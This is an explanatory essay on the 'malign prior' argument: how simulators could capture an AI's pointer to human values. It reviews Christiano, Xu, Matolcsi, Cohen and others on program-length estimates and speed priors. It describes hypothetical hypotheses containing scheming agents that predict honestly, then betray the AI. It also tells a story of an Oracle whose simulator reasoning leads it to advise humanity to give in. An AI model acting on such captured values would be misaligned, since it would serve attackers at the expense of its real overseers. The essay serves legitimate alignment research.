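# Defending an AI's pointer to human values against capture by simulators

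## How a pointer to human values can be captured

A value pointer is a rule that directs an AI to serve the values of a particular person or group without listing those values. Examples are "serve the humans who built you" and "do what the person at this terminal would want after reflection". Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use pointers because nobody can write the list. People disagree about what matters, hold values they cannot put into words and expect to change their minds. With a pointer, the AI can learn the values as it goes. It might use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a teacher and infers the goals behind the teacher's behavior, or extrapolation, which means working out what people would want after long and well-informed thought.

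Most natural pointers are indexical, meaning that what they refer to depends on who uses them and where, as with "here" and "my mother". Two AIs with the same code and memories can both use the phrase "my makers" and refer to different people, if different people made them. This is usually harmless, because an AI in a data center has one set of makers and there is little doubt who they are. It becomes a problem if the AI takes seriously the possibility that it is inside a simulation. "My makers" might then refer to whoever runs the simulation, and "the person at this terminal" might refer to a figure they control.

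Capture happens when an attacker makes the pointer pick out the attacker instead of the intended humans. The attacker is an agent that simulates or physically reproduces the AI's situation to influence what the AI does. A counterfeit human is something in the attacker's simulation that behaves like the intended human but has the attacker's values. Nearly all work on the subject is theoretical, and much of it is in forum posts and their comments.

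### One pointer, many possible worlds

An AI that is unsure which world it inhabits has no single referent for "my makers". It has a stock of hypotheses about the world and has to resolve the pointer separately inside each one. If it chooses by expected value, the score of an action *a* is

V(a) = P(h₁) · U₁(a) + P(h₂) · U₂(a) + …

where P(h₁) is the AI's probability for the first hypothesis and U₁(a) is how good the action would be, in that world, by the values of whoever the pointer picks out there. (The sum assumes that the AI can put different agents' values on a common scale, which is contentious in its own right.) An attacker who wants to steer such an AI does not have to break into it or touch its code. It is enough that the AI gives a high probability to a hypothesis in which the pointer lands on the attacker.

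So a lot depends on where the probabilities come from. The literature mostly uses the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every computer program that could produce the AI's observations as a hypothesis and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so a program ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, names two well-known problems. The weights depend on the choice of universal machine (roughly, the programming language used to measure length), and no computer can calculate them. Defenders answer the first problem by noting that different versions of the prior converge as data come in. Both problems come up again in the dispute over capture.

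The prior scores predictions of what the AI observes, so a hypothesis needs both a description of a universe and a bridge rule, which specifies which events in that universe are the AI's observations (for example, the data from a particular camera on a particular planet, in a particular format). Bridge rules can be long. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, considers the task of predicting what a particular person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The biggest simulation may have the shortest program, since the universe's starting conditions are probably simpler than Earth's and the prior doesn't penalize running time. But the program must also locate the typist, which may take very long instructions. Xu adds that a program could instead simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have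 a reason to simulate this one, and read off what the person types in their simulation.

Such a detour can be the shortest route, as Xu illustrates with an invented version of Python in which the programmer must write every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to do nearly anything is to write, with each character repeated ten times, the one command that runs ordinary Python code from a quoted string, and then write everything else normally inside the quotation marks. The command adds a fixed number of characters, and each instruction after that is only its normal length.

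### The argument, premise by premise

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign", meaning that some of its simplest hypotheses contain agents that would try to control its predictions. Xu's essay explains this argument, which needs only one more step to apply to value pointers.

The argument begins with the claim that very short programs can generate worlds with agents in them. Xu bases a plausible lower bound on their length on the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Hobbyists who compete to write the shortest code have written the rule in 6 bytes in one language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life, which is admittedly a non-expert's guess, and 2 for a rule about which cell to read. The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes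 as a reasonable range. Xu also guesses that the observations that identify one AI making one important decision take up at least a million bytes, far more than a program that generates a world full of agents.

The argument also requires some of these agents to have a motive to reproduce the AI's situation. If they discover that their own physics is simple, they can infer that programs containing them carry substantial weight in anyone's universal prior. By controlling their world's output at the right location, they could influence a decision in a universe they can't otherwise reach. Caring about such universes is unusual, but Xu points out that the argument needs only one simple universe whose inhabitants do.

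The attackers gain their advantage in the bridge rule. The honest hypothesis has to single out one sensor from everything in the physical universe, and the sensor's importance to somebody doesn't reduce the number of bits this takes. Attackers can place their copy of the AI's observations at whichever location in their own world takes the fewest bits to describe. They can also concentrate their efforts on important decisions in universes that use a version of the prior favoring their physics. Xu supposes that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Under these assumptions, ignoring the other universes gains the attackers 20 to 30 bits, and ignoring the other decisions gains them about 10 more. Participants in the debate call this the anthropic update.

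Wyeth (2025) explains the same advantage from the predictor's side in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the universal prior, has no built-in assumption that a computer is running it, so its observations could just as well come from inside a star or a dust cloud. The honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a machine built by intelligent creatures on an inhabited planet. A hypothesis about attackers needs almost no extra bits for most of this, because attackers would only target decision makers.

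The attackers' hypothesis also has to match everything the AI has seen so far and keep matching new observations until the attackers choose to deviate. Xu argues that this later switch need not make the program longer, because it isn't written into the program. The program specifies a simple world in which agents arise, and those agents decide to predict well now and exploit the AI's trust later. Checking predictions before the switch can't distinguish this hypothesis from the honest one, because both make the same predictions until then.

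A simulator can capture an AI's value pointer without causing the AI to make a false prediction. A commenter in the discussion of Christiano's argument imagined an alien superintelligence named Mu with strong incentives to simulate an AI that learns its goals by watching a human. In Mu's simulation, the AI watches a "muman", which has Mu's values and acts like a human only to take over the learning process. Within that hypothesis, the AI correctly resolves its pointer to Mu's values. The commenter added that if the AI already knew what it valued, it could act as though it were outside the simulation, where its choices have far more effect. (Updateless decision procedures formalize this by choosing a whole policy before asking which copy one is.) But an AI with a pointer does not yet know what it values, and Mu attacks whatever process the AI uses to find out.

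Values are in one respect easier to capture than predictions. An attacker who controls a predictor must at some point make it predict something false, and if the AI is really in the ordinary world, the next observation refutes the attacker's hypothesis. But if the pointer refers to what the person at the terminal would want after centuries of reflection, the AI will never observe the answer. The correct hypothesis and the attacker's can predict exactly the same keystrokes and differ only in what the person would want after reflecting.

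### The size of the advantage

Let W be the real-world hypothesis, that the AI's observations come from the ordinary physical world and its real makers. Let S be a simulator hypothesis, which predicts the same observations so far but attributes them to attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for W is 400 bits long and the shortest program for S is 380. W might need 150 bits for physics and 250 for the bridge rule that locates the AI's observations in the physical world, while S might need 170 bits for the attackers' stranger universe and 210 for finding where they put the data.

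W has a weight of 2^−400 and S has a weight of 2^−380, so S starts ahead by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576. Observations so far leave this ratio unchanged because both hypotheses give them the same probability. If these are the only two candidates, the AI assigns W a probability of about one in a million. The real humans' values enter the sum V(a) with that weight, and the attacker's values get the remaining weight. If the AI is actually in the ordinary world, it then uses real resources for the attacker's ends, as the attacker intended.

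S also does not have to be a single hypothesis. Together, 1,024 separate simulator hypotheses at 390 bits each would have the same weight as one at 380 bits. An argument against one particular attacker would therefore help a designer very little.

Twenty bits is small compared with the uncertainty in any real estimate. Xu's range for the attackers' universe alone, 10 to 1,000 bytes, spans nearly 8,000 bits. The example shows that even a slightly shorter S than W would have large consequences, but it is not evidence that S is shorter.

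### Doubts about the threat

Several people have tried to show that the universal prior isn't malign, or that it wouldn't matter if it were. Their posts make up a fair part of the debate indexed in GreaterWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*.

Charlie Steiner expected the universal prior to be harmless and tried to confirm this by estimating how many bits the honest explanation and the attackers' explanation each need. For the honest one, he estimated a few hundred bits to specify the universe and under a few thousand for the design of a simple computer. Picking out this computer among all the similar ones that quantum physics allows could take far more. The attackers need about as many bits for the universe and the reading rule, so the comparison depends on this last step. They only have to find the AI among those who use the universal prior. If a universe contains exactly one such user, finding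 it takes few bits beyond those that specify the universe, and the attackers win, but their advantage disappears if every comparable observer in that universe uses the prior. Steiner concluded that the attack works against the first important use of the prior but is still a curiosity, because nobody has a device that computes the prior and practical methods leave out worlds they cannot simulate.

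The conclusion is less comforting for the first very capable AI, which is about as close to a unique and important user as one could find. On practical methods, the commenter who invented the muman had already objected that any realistic AI must model surroundings far more complicated than itself. It can only do this by reasoning abstractly, and it can reason the same way about who might be simulating it. Steiner replies that working out what the attackers would want, without running their universe, may be hopeless. If so, an AI might believe S and have no idea whom it was serving, which would defeat the attackers' plan but do little to help the humans.

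The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior, so agents who live inside programs can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. They can study only computable procedures that people might adopt. People who want answers in reasonable time will adopt procedures that favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it outputs anything about the AI is very slow. So although the attackers can influence the universal prior, they can't analyze it, and their programs are too slow to influence the practical procedures they can analyze. A commenter replied that manipulation does not require a full simulation of the target. For example, an expert on an advisory panel can guess how a government will weigh the advice of its ten experts, and tailor his own advice accordingly, without simulating the government.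 Nostalgebraist was not persuaded. He argued that when a system contains approximations of itself, small errors may compound until the approximate case looks nothing like the ideal one. Nobody in the exchange produced a formal model that would settle the matter.

Michael Cohen estimated how many bits each step of the attack takes. He assumed that a program's inhabitants cannot see its output, so they have to guess which events in their world it reports. His point estimates were 18 bits for agents to arise, 18 for the program not to have started its output before they do, 40 for correctly guessing an output they can control, 15 for deciding to imitate sequences that matter elsewhere, and 5 for the eventual betrayal, for a total of 96 bits. He estimated 30 bits for a program with no scheming agents that directly encodes the idea of "strings that important decision makers see" and then continues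 them honestly. On those figures, the honest program has 2^66 times the attackers' weight.

Christiano answered that a camera on Earth is a terrible output channel, because any program that reads one must contain a long and peculiar rule for finding it. A civilization that wants a program to find its message can write it in many places at once and choose the places that are easiest to describe, such as the most energetic events in its universe. He challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading a camera that is at least as simple as any rule for reading something a civilization could control. Cohen lowered his 40 bits to 25 but kept his view of the overall balance. His ranges were wide (18 to 150 bits for the original guess about the output), so the 66-bit margin is uncertain.

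Wyeth began as a skeptic of the argument and was partly persuaded. His conditions for the attackers' world include that it must be simple, evolve intelligence fairly early, have computing power to spare and contain a civilization that cares a great deal about universes it cannot touch. Several such civilizations might also have to coordinate. The attackers' position weakens as time passes without an intervention, because only a limited number of moments can be both pivotal and simple to describe, but Wyeth thinks this happens slowly enough for the worry to last many years. He finds no clear logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

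These estimates differ by dozens of bits, sometimes by far more, and a difference of twenty bits is enough for odds of a million to one in either direction. Nobody can say that capture would succeed, but a designer who relies on W being the shorter program is assuming something that nobody knows to be true.

### Capture without the universal prior

Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the threat of capture depends little on the universal prior, so building an AI that has nothing to do with that prior may not avoid it. He relies instead on the simulation argument, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom: if advanced civilizations run many simulations of a certain situation, then most of those who find themselves in that situation are in a simulation.

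Matolcsi illustrates the capture with a story about an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity faces territorial demands from an alien neighbor and asks how likely its President is to approve, ten years later, of having gone to war or of having given in. By any normal calculation, humanity would win, and war would look better in hindsight. But the Oracle reasons that a brief simulation containing only itself and its inputs takes very little computing power, so there may be millions of simulated decisions for each real one of this importance. It concludes that whoever runs these simulations probably wants to sway Oracles in real universes. It then estimates what such simulators tend to value and finds that the aliens' values are more common among them than humanity's. In a simulation run by beings with those values, giving in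 would lead to a report that the President is content. So the Oracle advises giving in, and if it is in the real world, humanity loses territory by following its advice.

A pointer can fail in the same way, but the argument is simpler and doesn't involve programs or bits. If most instances of an AI in this position owe their existence to simulators, then "whoever made me" refers to simulators in most of the cases the AI considers. Matolcsi uses the universal prior only because an infinite universe contains infinitely many instances of everything, so "most" has no meaning until the instances are weighted. In his version the simulators succeed by running a great many simulations, whereas in Christiano's they may run just one, at a place in their universe that takes very few bits to describe.

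This weakens some of the doubts. Nostalgebraist's objection concerned agents who must reason about an uncomputable ideal, but Matolcsi's simulators only have to anticipate a machine that somebody could build. Cohen's point about invisible outputs no longer applies, since nothing here depends on where a program reads its data. Other objections remain. There must still be many simulators, and they must be willing to devote resources to this. They might also want incompatible things, so that their influence cancels. Xu considers cancellation and doubts it, since one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Matolcsi offers a more worrying reason to doubt it, which is that all possible simulators share an interest in humanity ceding power to an AI that estimates and serves the simulators' values, and they could settle their disagreements afterwards.

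Matolcsi traces the Oracle's failure to two mistakes. First, its probability of being in a simulation differs from the one its human users should hold. A poor farmer in the territory that changes hands can fairly ask why anyone who only wanted to influence an Oracle would simulate his life in such detail. The Oracle replies that, most likely, nobody did, and that he does not exist beyond the sentence it has just heard. Second, and more importantly in Matolcsi's view, the Oracle considers only probabilities when it should weight them by how much depends on the decision. A real choice about the border affects a large part of a universe, while a simulated one affects whatever the simulation's owners have set aside for it. The real case can therefore outweigh the simulated one even when it is very unlikely.

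That looks like a good fix for an Oracle with known goals. But with a value pointer, it runs into the muman problem again, because judging how much is at stake requires a standard of what matters, and the AI was supposed to get that standard from the pointer. Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in practice in the intermediate term, and expects more ordinary obstacles to a truthful Oracle to come first.

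### Three hard cases and a harmless one

Attackers can reproduce an AI's situation in more than one way, and a defense that stops one may do nothing against another. Three cases provide a fair test of a defense.

In a full simulation, the attackers use their own machines to simulate the AI's surroundings in detail, including the human at the terminal, and change whatever they like when the time comes. Most people imagine the attack this way. It takes an enormous amount of computation, because a program for S has to run the attackers' universe and, inside it, a simulation of ours. One could also argue that the simulated people are "not real" and that a well-drafted pointer could exclude them for that reason.

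A physical "zoo" planet could capture the pointer to human values with a real planet and a real human, without a second layer of simulation. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post that came out of conversations with Christiano and others, supposes that aliens use some of the many galaxies available to them to build planets like those on which life evolves naturally. Nanobots on each planet influence what the relevant human says at the relevant time.

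Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, compared the program lengths in such a case, measured in bits. Suppose the AI's world and the attackers' world have the same laws of physics. The programs for the real planet and for a replica each need those laws, a set of starting conditions and a pointer to the planet or replica. The attackers' civilization and its nanobots add nothing to the length, since they develop out of the starting conditions. Each replica therefore gets about as much weight as the original. If the attackers build a trillion replicas, together they outweigh the original by a factor of a trillion, or roughly 40 bits. Wei Dai says this figure depends on advanced civilizations being fairly likely to attempt such attacks. He adds that the attackers can stop a replica once its intervention is over and restart it from an untouched copy of the real history, so the replicas' total weight need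 not fall as uneventful years pass.

Another kind of program is compact and reasons abstractly, without simulating a planet or aliens. It consists of something like a general reasoning algorithm, given the laws of physics, which estimates how likely Earth is to be in a zoo and what the aliens running it would show the AI next. *Some problems with making induction benign* suggests that such a program could be both short and fast, so a speed prior, which lowers a program's weight for its running time as well as its length, may not be enough. A commenter on the post doubted this, asking whether the program would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would send. The answer depends on how predictable the aliens are. An estimate may be enough if their conduct follows from general considerations, such as a shared interest in gaining control. But if it depends on the details of their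 history, the program would lack information that only the slow simulation could supply.

Little goes wrong when S is true, or the AI believes it, if the simulators copied the humans faithfully and leave them alone. The simulated person at the terminal then has the same values as the original, so the pointer leads to those values under either hypothesis and the AI does not need to know which world it is in. Matolcsi makes a related point about beliefs. If the AI and the humans shared the same probability of being in a simulation, the humans might well want the AI to act on it, since they too would like things to go well if they are simulated. Even with faithful copies, the AI might try to win the simulators' favor on the copies' behalf by doing something that is wise inside a simulation but ruinous outside one. But its goals would at least be human goals, and a defense that rejects every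 hypothesis that includes a simulator would reject this one too.

### Two separate tasks

In the discussion under *Some problems with making induction benign*, a commenter divided the problem into two tiers. The first is to keep the probability of the correct hypothesis in the same range as those of the malicious ones, and the second is to act well while both kinds remain plausible. In the invented example, the first task means closing a gap of about 20 bits, by reducing the prior's penalty on W or increasing its penalty on S. The second begins once the odds are roughly even, when the AI must decide how to act while believing there is a one-in-two chance that the person in front of it is a counterfeit. The tasks need different tools, because a prior alone cannot settle that decision, and a decision rule that works well at even odds may fail when the odds are a million to one.

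For the first task, the commenter proposed letting the AI's hypotheses refer to its own source code while adding almost nothing to their length. "Find the place in spacetime where this code is running" would then be a short bridge rule, and W would no longer need a long description to locate the AI. The designers might supply a model of physics in the same way, or the bridge rules themselves. (Another approach describes the world from outside, without bridge rules.) Attackers who run the AI's code can use the same shortcut, so it removes an advantage that S had over W but gives W none of its own, which would be far from enough against a trillion zoo planets.

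For the second task, the same commenter suggested that the AI settle for less than the teacher's ultimate values. The AI can predict the teacher's behavior confidently while its hypotheses agree, but it becomes uncertain when they disagree. The attackers will presumably delay the disagreement until after any test the designers could run. Under the proposal, the AI would heavily discount the periods it is uncertain about and learn only the teacher's near-term aims, such as keeping options open or gathering resources, which the commenter called instrumental goals. A real human and a muman would look alike over the near term, and an AI that helped with those goals would be helping the real human if there was one. Someone who replied to the comment compared the idea to "knows what it knows" learning, in which an algorithm gives no answer when it isn't sure. They thought the idea was decent if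 the designers are content with instrumental goals and have some plan for using such a limited AI to build whatever comes next.

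## Speed priors: penalizing hypotheses that take long to compute

In the invented example, the simulator hypothesis S starts 20 bits ahead because the universal prior depends only on a program's length. A program that runs an alien universe until a civilization evolves, and then reads off that civilization's forgery, has the same weight as an equally long program that finishes in a second. A speed prior gives slow programs less weight, which could erase or reverse S's lead if S takes far more computation than the real-world hypothesis W. Speed priors predate the worry about simulators, and part of their original appeal was that a computer can calculate them, at least in principle.

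### How to charge for time

Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, proposed a measure of complexity that adds a charge for running time to a program's length. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) among all programs p that print x

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. Kolmogorov complexity, the measure behind the universal prior, is the same without the second term. Because of the logarithm, doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit of length. A 400-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 420, and so does a 410-bit program that runs for about a thousand.

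This trade-off comes from a search method. Someone looking for a program that prints x can't run the candidates one at a time, since some never stop. In round i, Levin's method runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time and each new round doubles it. If p prints x, it does so in the first round whose number is at least |p| + log₂ t(p, x).

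*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) turned the search into a probability distribution. Schmidhuber objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He derived the new prior from a postulate in his earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, which says that the total probability of everything the fastest general method can't compute within time t must be inversely proportional to t. Each round of the search takes about twice the resources of the one before, so it gets half as much weight.

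You can sample from this distribution with a coin and a computer. You toss the coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, the computer gets a budget of 2^i steps. As it runs, each time it needs another bit of the program, you toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the budget. Long programs are therefore less likely for two reasons, because the coin must produce every bit correctly and each bit halves the time available.

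Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, made the double charge explicit and proposed a variant that charges for length only once. The contribution of a single program p to each prior is

Schmidhuber's prior: 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), up to a constant factor

The variant, S_Kt: 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

For some attacks, the choice between them changes the odds by many powers of two.

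### What the theorems promise

A prior that resists simulators is of little use if it predicts badly. Filan and colleagues proved that S_Kt predicts well whenever the true probabilities are reasonably easy to compute, in the sense that some program can estimate them to within a constant factor in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the data). If a predictor that already knew the true probabilities would have an expected loss of L over n predictions, the expected loss under S_Kt is higher by at most

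2D + 2√(L·D)

where D grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. If the data follow a fixed rule that a program can compute in polynomial time, S_Kt makes only logarithmically many mistakes. Schmidhuber's prior has the same guarantee for such rule-bound sequences, but whether it does as well on random ones is an open question, and the paper's guess is that it doesn't.

Another result comes closer to a theorem against simulators. If one program prints the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, then the combined contribution of all programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) shrinks toward zero as n increases.

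Unfortunately, the theorem only concerns how fast the number of steps grows. A program that always takes a quintillion times as many steps as W has the same rate of growth, so the theorem doesn't imply that its share will vanish. Much of an attacker's overhead could be a constant factor like this, because the long wait for a civilization to evolve happens only once, and after that each new observation may take some fixed multiple of the steps it takes under W.

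The bound on mistakes also doesn't restrict when they occur. The base-two logarithm of a million is about 20, and the bound omits constants that depend on the environment. A guarantee that allows even a few dozen errors in a million predictions allows one at the moment that matters most, and an attacker doesn't need any prediction errors to capture a value pointer.

The same paper shows that a program can approximate Schmidhuber's prior as closely as desired in exponential time, and S_Kt in doubly exponential time, but neither in polynomial time. The proof of the negative result is by contradiction. If a polynomial-time approximation existed, a fast program could use it to generate a sequence that always continues with the symbol the approximation rates less likely. A predictor using the approximation would be wrong at every step, but by the earlier theorem it would make only a few mistakes,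 because a fast program generates the sequence.

A drawback of speed priors is that they are computable, so attackers who live inside programs can analyze them, given enough time. One reason to doubt the original threat was that such attackers cannot analyze a prior that no program can compute.

### How much the simulators lose

In the running example, W is 400 bits long and S is 380. The table gives the odds in favor of S under three priors, using invented figures for how many steps S takes per step of W.

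| Kind of program for S | Steps relative to W | Universal prior | S_Kt | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 2^60 | 2^20 | 2^−40 | 2^−20 |
| Costlier full simulation | 10^30 | 2^20 | about 2^−80 | about 2^−60 |
| Compact reasoner | 2^5 | 2^20 | 2^15 | 2^35 |

In the top row, the defense works as intended. An AI that gives W a probability of about one in a million under the universal prior gives S about one in a trillion under S_Kt. Schmidhuber's prior is less effective because it also doubles S's 20-bit advantage in length, but it still gives S a probability of one in a million.

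The second row shows how slowly a logarithmic penalty grows. A simulation that takes 10^30 times as much computation as W loses only about 100 bits relative to W. That is more than enough to cancel a 20-bit lead for S, but nobody knows the real lead to within 100 bits. The penalty would cancel a 1,000-bit lead only if the program for S took about 10^301 times as long to run as W.

It also isn't obvious that S is slower by anything like a factor of 2^60. Running one universe inside another need not take much extra computation. Schmidhuber pointed out that an inhabitant of a computed universe could build a machine that computes all universes, and that this machine would be slower than the original by only a constant factor if the inhabitant's own universe takes little enough computation to run. S's extra computation goes mostly to parts of the attackers' universe unrelated to the simulation.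 But W has the same kind of overhead, since it computes galaxies to arrive at one AI and one terminal. If the attackers live in a small, simple universe and simulate a single room convincingly, S might be faster than W.

A speed penalty is even less effective against a zoo of physical replica planets. If the zoo's universe has the same physics as ours, a replica's program runs the same universe as W, but for longer. Suppose the attackers build their zoo when the universe is ten times as old, and the time needed to compute the universe is proportional to its age. Each replica then loses log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, but a trillion replicas together gain about 40 bits from their number.

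In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor explains the appeal of a speed penalty in the zoo case. It should be possible to predict a human in a sealed room without thinking about aliens, and a penalty on computation would count against the zoo because the zoo has a large surrounding context. But the real Earth has a large surrounding context too. The penalty therefore favors a program that models only the room over one that models either the zoo or Earth, and does little to distinguish the zoo from Earth.

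### Programs that reason instead of simulating

Taylor still expected the speed prior to fail because of the compact reasoner in the last row of the table, which starts from the laws of physics and estimates how likely Earth is to be in a zoo without running a universe. Taylor suggests it could do this with algorithms similar to logical inductors, which give reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. If such a program is as short as the full simulation but needs only 32 steps for each step of W, it loses 5 bits of its 20-bit advantage under S_Kt and is still favored by about 33,000 to one. Under Schmidhuber's prior, its lead grows to about 34 billion to one, because that prior counts its brevity twice.

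The commenter who thought the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens also could not see how a zoo Earth with an alien-controlled signal would ever get more weight than an Earth that nobody controls. The commenter suggested that the claim only makes sense if there are many possible zoos whose aliens are simple to describe, each with a weight close to the real Earth's, which together outweigh it.

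The need to simulate the aliens is a bigger obstacle to corrupting predictions than to capturing value pointers. An attacker can corrupt a prediction only if the reasoner works out the particular bits the attacker would send. For a pointer to be captured, the reasoner only needs to predict normal human behavior and conclude that the person at the terminal is probably a counterfeit. It would still have to estimate what the counterfeit's makers want before the AI could serve them, but acting on even a crude estimate might do a lot of damage.

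Another forum discussion, about using such priors to define a human mathematically, produced a more general argument for speed penalties. One participant doubted that they would give any protection, since an actual human is unlikely to be the fastest predictor of a human's decisions, and a hostile AI could build faster ones if a little error was acceptable. The reply was that the hostile AI must be compared with the best prediction algorithm of about the same length. An AI inside a program has to learn what to imitate. If this is specified in the program, the program would run faster without the AI, because the imitation could run by itself. If the AI finds out by simulating the universe, it is slow and is penalized.

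Taylor's reasoner complicates this argument because it fits neither case. Like the AI that simulates a universe, it starts with only the laws of physics, but it avoids the computation that the simulation requires. Whether such a program exists depends on how much a reasoner with limited computation can infer about one person on one planet from physics and past observations, and none of these discussions includes an estimate.

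### Precomputed answers

The most detailed examination of a speed penalty is in the comments on Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The paper proposes an agent that works inside a sealed box and learns about the world with a speed-weighted prior. Cohen offered prizes for objections, and Christiano won $90 for one of them.

Cohen's prior differs from Levin's measure in two ways. It multiplies a world model's weight by a number β, smaller than one, for every step the model takes during an episode (one round of the agent's work), so the penalty in bits grows linearly with running time, whereas Levin's grows logarithmically. It also treats each world model as a separate machine with its own description, and doesn't penalize the time needed to produce that description.

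Christiano supposed that the intended physics takes at least 10^15 steps per episode, which he considered conservative, and that β is below 0.999. The speed penalty on the intended model is then more than a trillion bits, whereas Levin's measure would give a penalty of about 50 bits for the same number of steps. Another model could use the same physics with an added instruction to compute the right predictions in advance for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first N episodes, and store them in a lookup table. Its description is longer only by a constant and the few bits needed to specify N. Once the table is built, the model only has to look up its answers, so it is very fast.

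The intended model wins only if the version with the table is about a trillion bits longer, which requires an N so large that no shorter program can specify it. Such numbers, known as busy beaver numbers, grow faster than any computable function, so the agent would become extremely capable long before the speed penalty had any effect. Attackers can also use this loophole, because a program can run their whole universe while writing the table, and the speed penalty doesn't count those steps.

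Cohen agreed. He recalled considering precomputation while working on the proof, which concerns behavior in the limit of many episodes, but he hadn't noticed how severe the problem was before the limit. He thought there was perhaps a one-in-five chance that programs containing attackers dominated his prior at finite times, and he accepted that this risk was far too high.

He suggested penalizing the entire run, including the time spent filling the table, with a weight of 2^(−|p|) · β^(cT), where T is the total running time and c is a small constant. A table that covers every possible sequence of actions takes exponentially longer to fill with each additional episode, so even a tiny c would rule it out. A program that could guess the agent's actions would need only one line of the table, and c would have to be much larger to rule it out. Christiano pointed out that such a program would also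 have to guess every random event in the observations, so its running time would grow exponentially with the amount of randomness it had to match. Cohen welcomed this but was reluctant to rely on it, because a safeguard that depends on randomness would fail in a deterministic world.

Levin's measure, S_Kt and Schmidhuber's prior don't have the loophole because they count all of a program's steps, including those it spends on a table. If the loophole were closed in Cohen's version, the values he proposed for the sake of discussion (β = 0.9 and c = 1/20) would give 10^15 steps a penalty of about 7.6 trillion bits, and no program that runs real physics in detail would have any appreciable weight.

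### Reasoners that find good approximations

Christiano and Wei Dai had another objection, which applies even if the prior penalizes precomputation. If full physics is too slow, the designers must hope that the AI will settle on a fast approximation of it. Fast approximations are full of shortcuts and special cases, so they take many bits to write down. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits and a good approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger than n. A program that contains the approximation has a length of about N. But a program that contains a capable reasoner needs only about n bits to get to the laws of physics, and the reasoner can derive the approximation from them. The prior therefore favors the program with the reasoner, even though the designers wanted to keep out reasoners with goals of their own.

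One of Cohen's answers was that the comparison is unfair, because it compares a reasoner that has seen the evidence with a prior that hasn't. He argued that good reasoning amounts to updating on evidence, which the AI will also do. Christiano replied that, besides updating, the reasoner works out how closely each candidate approximation matches the physics, so it can reject bad candidates before their predictions fail.

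Cohen also argued that a program that does science and then betrays its user must be longer than one that only does science. People have long disagreed about whether the betrayal requires extra bits.

Cohen then tried to describe a harmless competitor, a program that takes the slow, correct model and searches for the best approximation that runs in a much shorter time. Such a program takes few bits to write and involves no agent. Christiano answered that a blind search through all possible approximations is so slow that any penalty strong enough to exclude an alien civilization would exclude the search too. Cohen proposed a cleverer search that stops at the first approximation within a fixed tolerance. Christiano asked for an example of such a search that no goal-directed agent could beat by being either shorter or faster. Cohen didn't have one, but he expected one to exist, because the powerful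 algorithms that people find useful tend to have short descriptions, and a program can contain such an algorithm without containing the people who discovered it. Christiano later said that he had misread a detail of Cohen's prior on which the discussion had depended, but Cohen thought his own points would hold either way.

Cohen's last defense was to have the agent act on the single most probable world model instead of averaging over all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that W is 400 bits long and that 1,024 simulator hypotheses are 405 bits each, all with the same running time. Together they outweigh W by 32 to one, so they would dominate the weighted sum V(a). But W is more probable than any one of them, so an agent that uses only the top model would act on W. Cohen thought that under averaging, attackers with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight might be able to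 take over. Under his rule, a single attacker would have to be the most probable model, because attackers can't pool their weight. Christiano doubted that this would help, because he expected the simplest model of most possible physical worlds to contain a scheming agent anyway.

After the exchange, Christiano thought the only good arguments for a speed penalty apply in the limit where the prior depends almost entirely on running time rather than simplicity, since only such a penalty rules out reasoning altogether. The penalty must be stronger if the world's physics takes more computation.

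### The penalty on the real world

A penalty that heavy would also eliminate W. The physical world is simple to describe but very slow to compute, so W loses weight whenever the designers increase the penalty. That weight goes to quickly computed imitations of whatever the AI observes.

The time penalty was originally meant to produce some shift in this direction. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, noted that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the simplest specification of a human's behavior will essentially be that description, from which we learn nothing about the human in particular. Penalizing computation time is a natural way to favor programs that describe only the person.

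In the discussion about defining a human mathematically, one participant estimated that replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Levin complexity would add at most 10,000 bits to the complexity of a description of the whole universe. The participant considered this quite small compared with the length of a description of a person from scratch. If so, a logarithmic penalty does not remove W. It doesn't remove the attackers' universe either, unless that universe takes much more computation to run than ours.

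The questioner in that discussion was not convinced that a person could be specified so briefly by starting from the universe. Human evolution involved a great deal of quantum randomness, so a program that starts from physics may need very many bits to specify how the random events turned out, or equivalently which branch of a quantum multiverse contains this person. Another participant replied that the surprise people experience over a lifetime of observations puts a rough upper limit on that number, and that a brain scan contains so much information that describing the universe and locating the person in it is probably still shorter. This participant suspected that whole-universe descriptions would dominate but was not sure.

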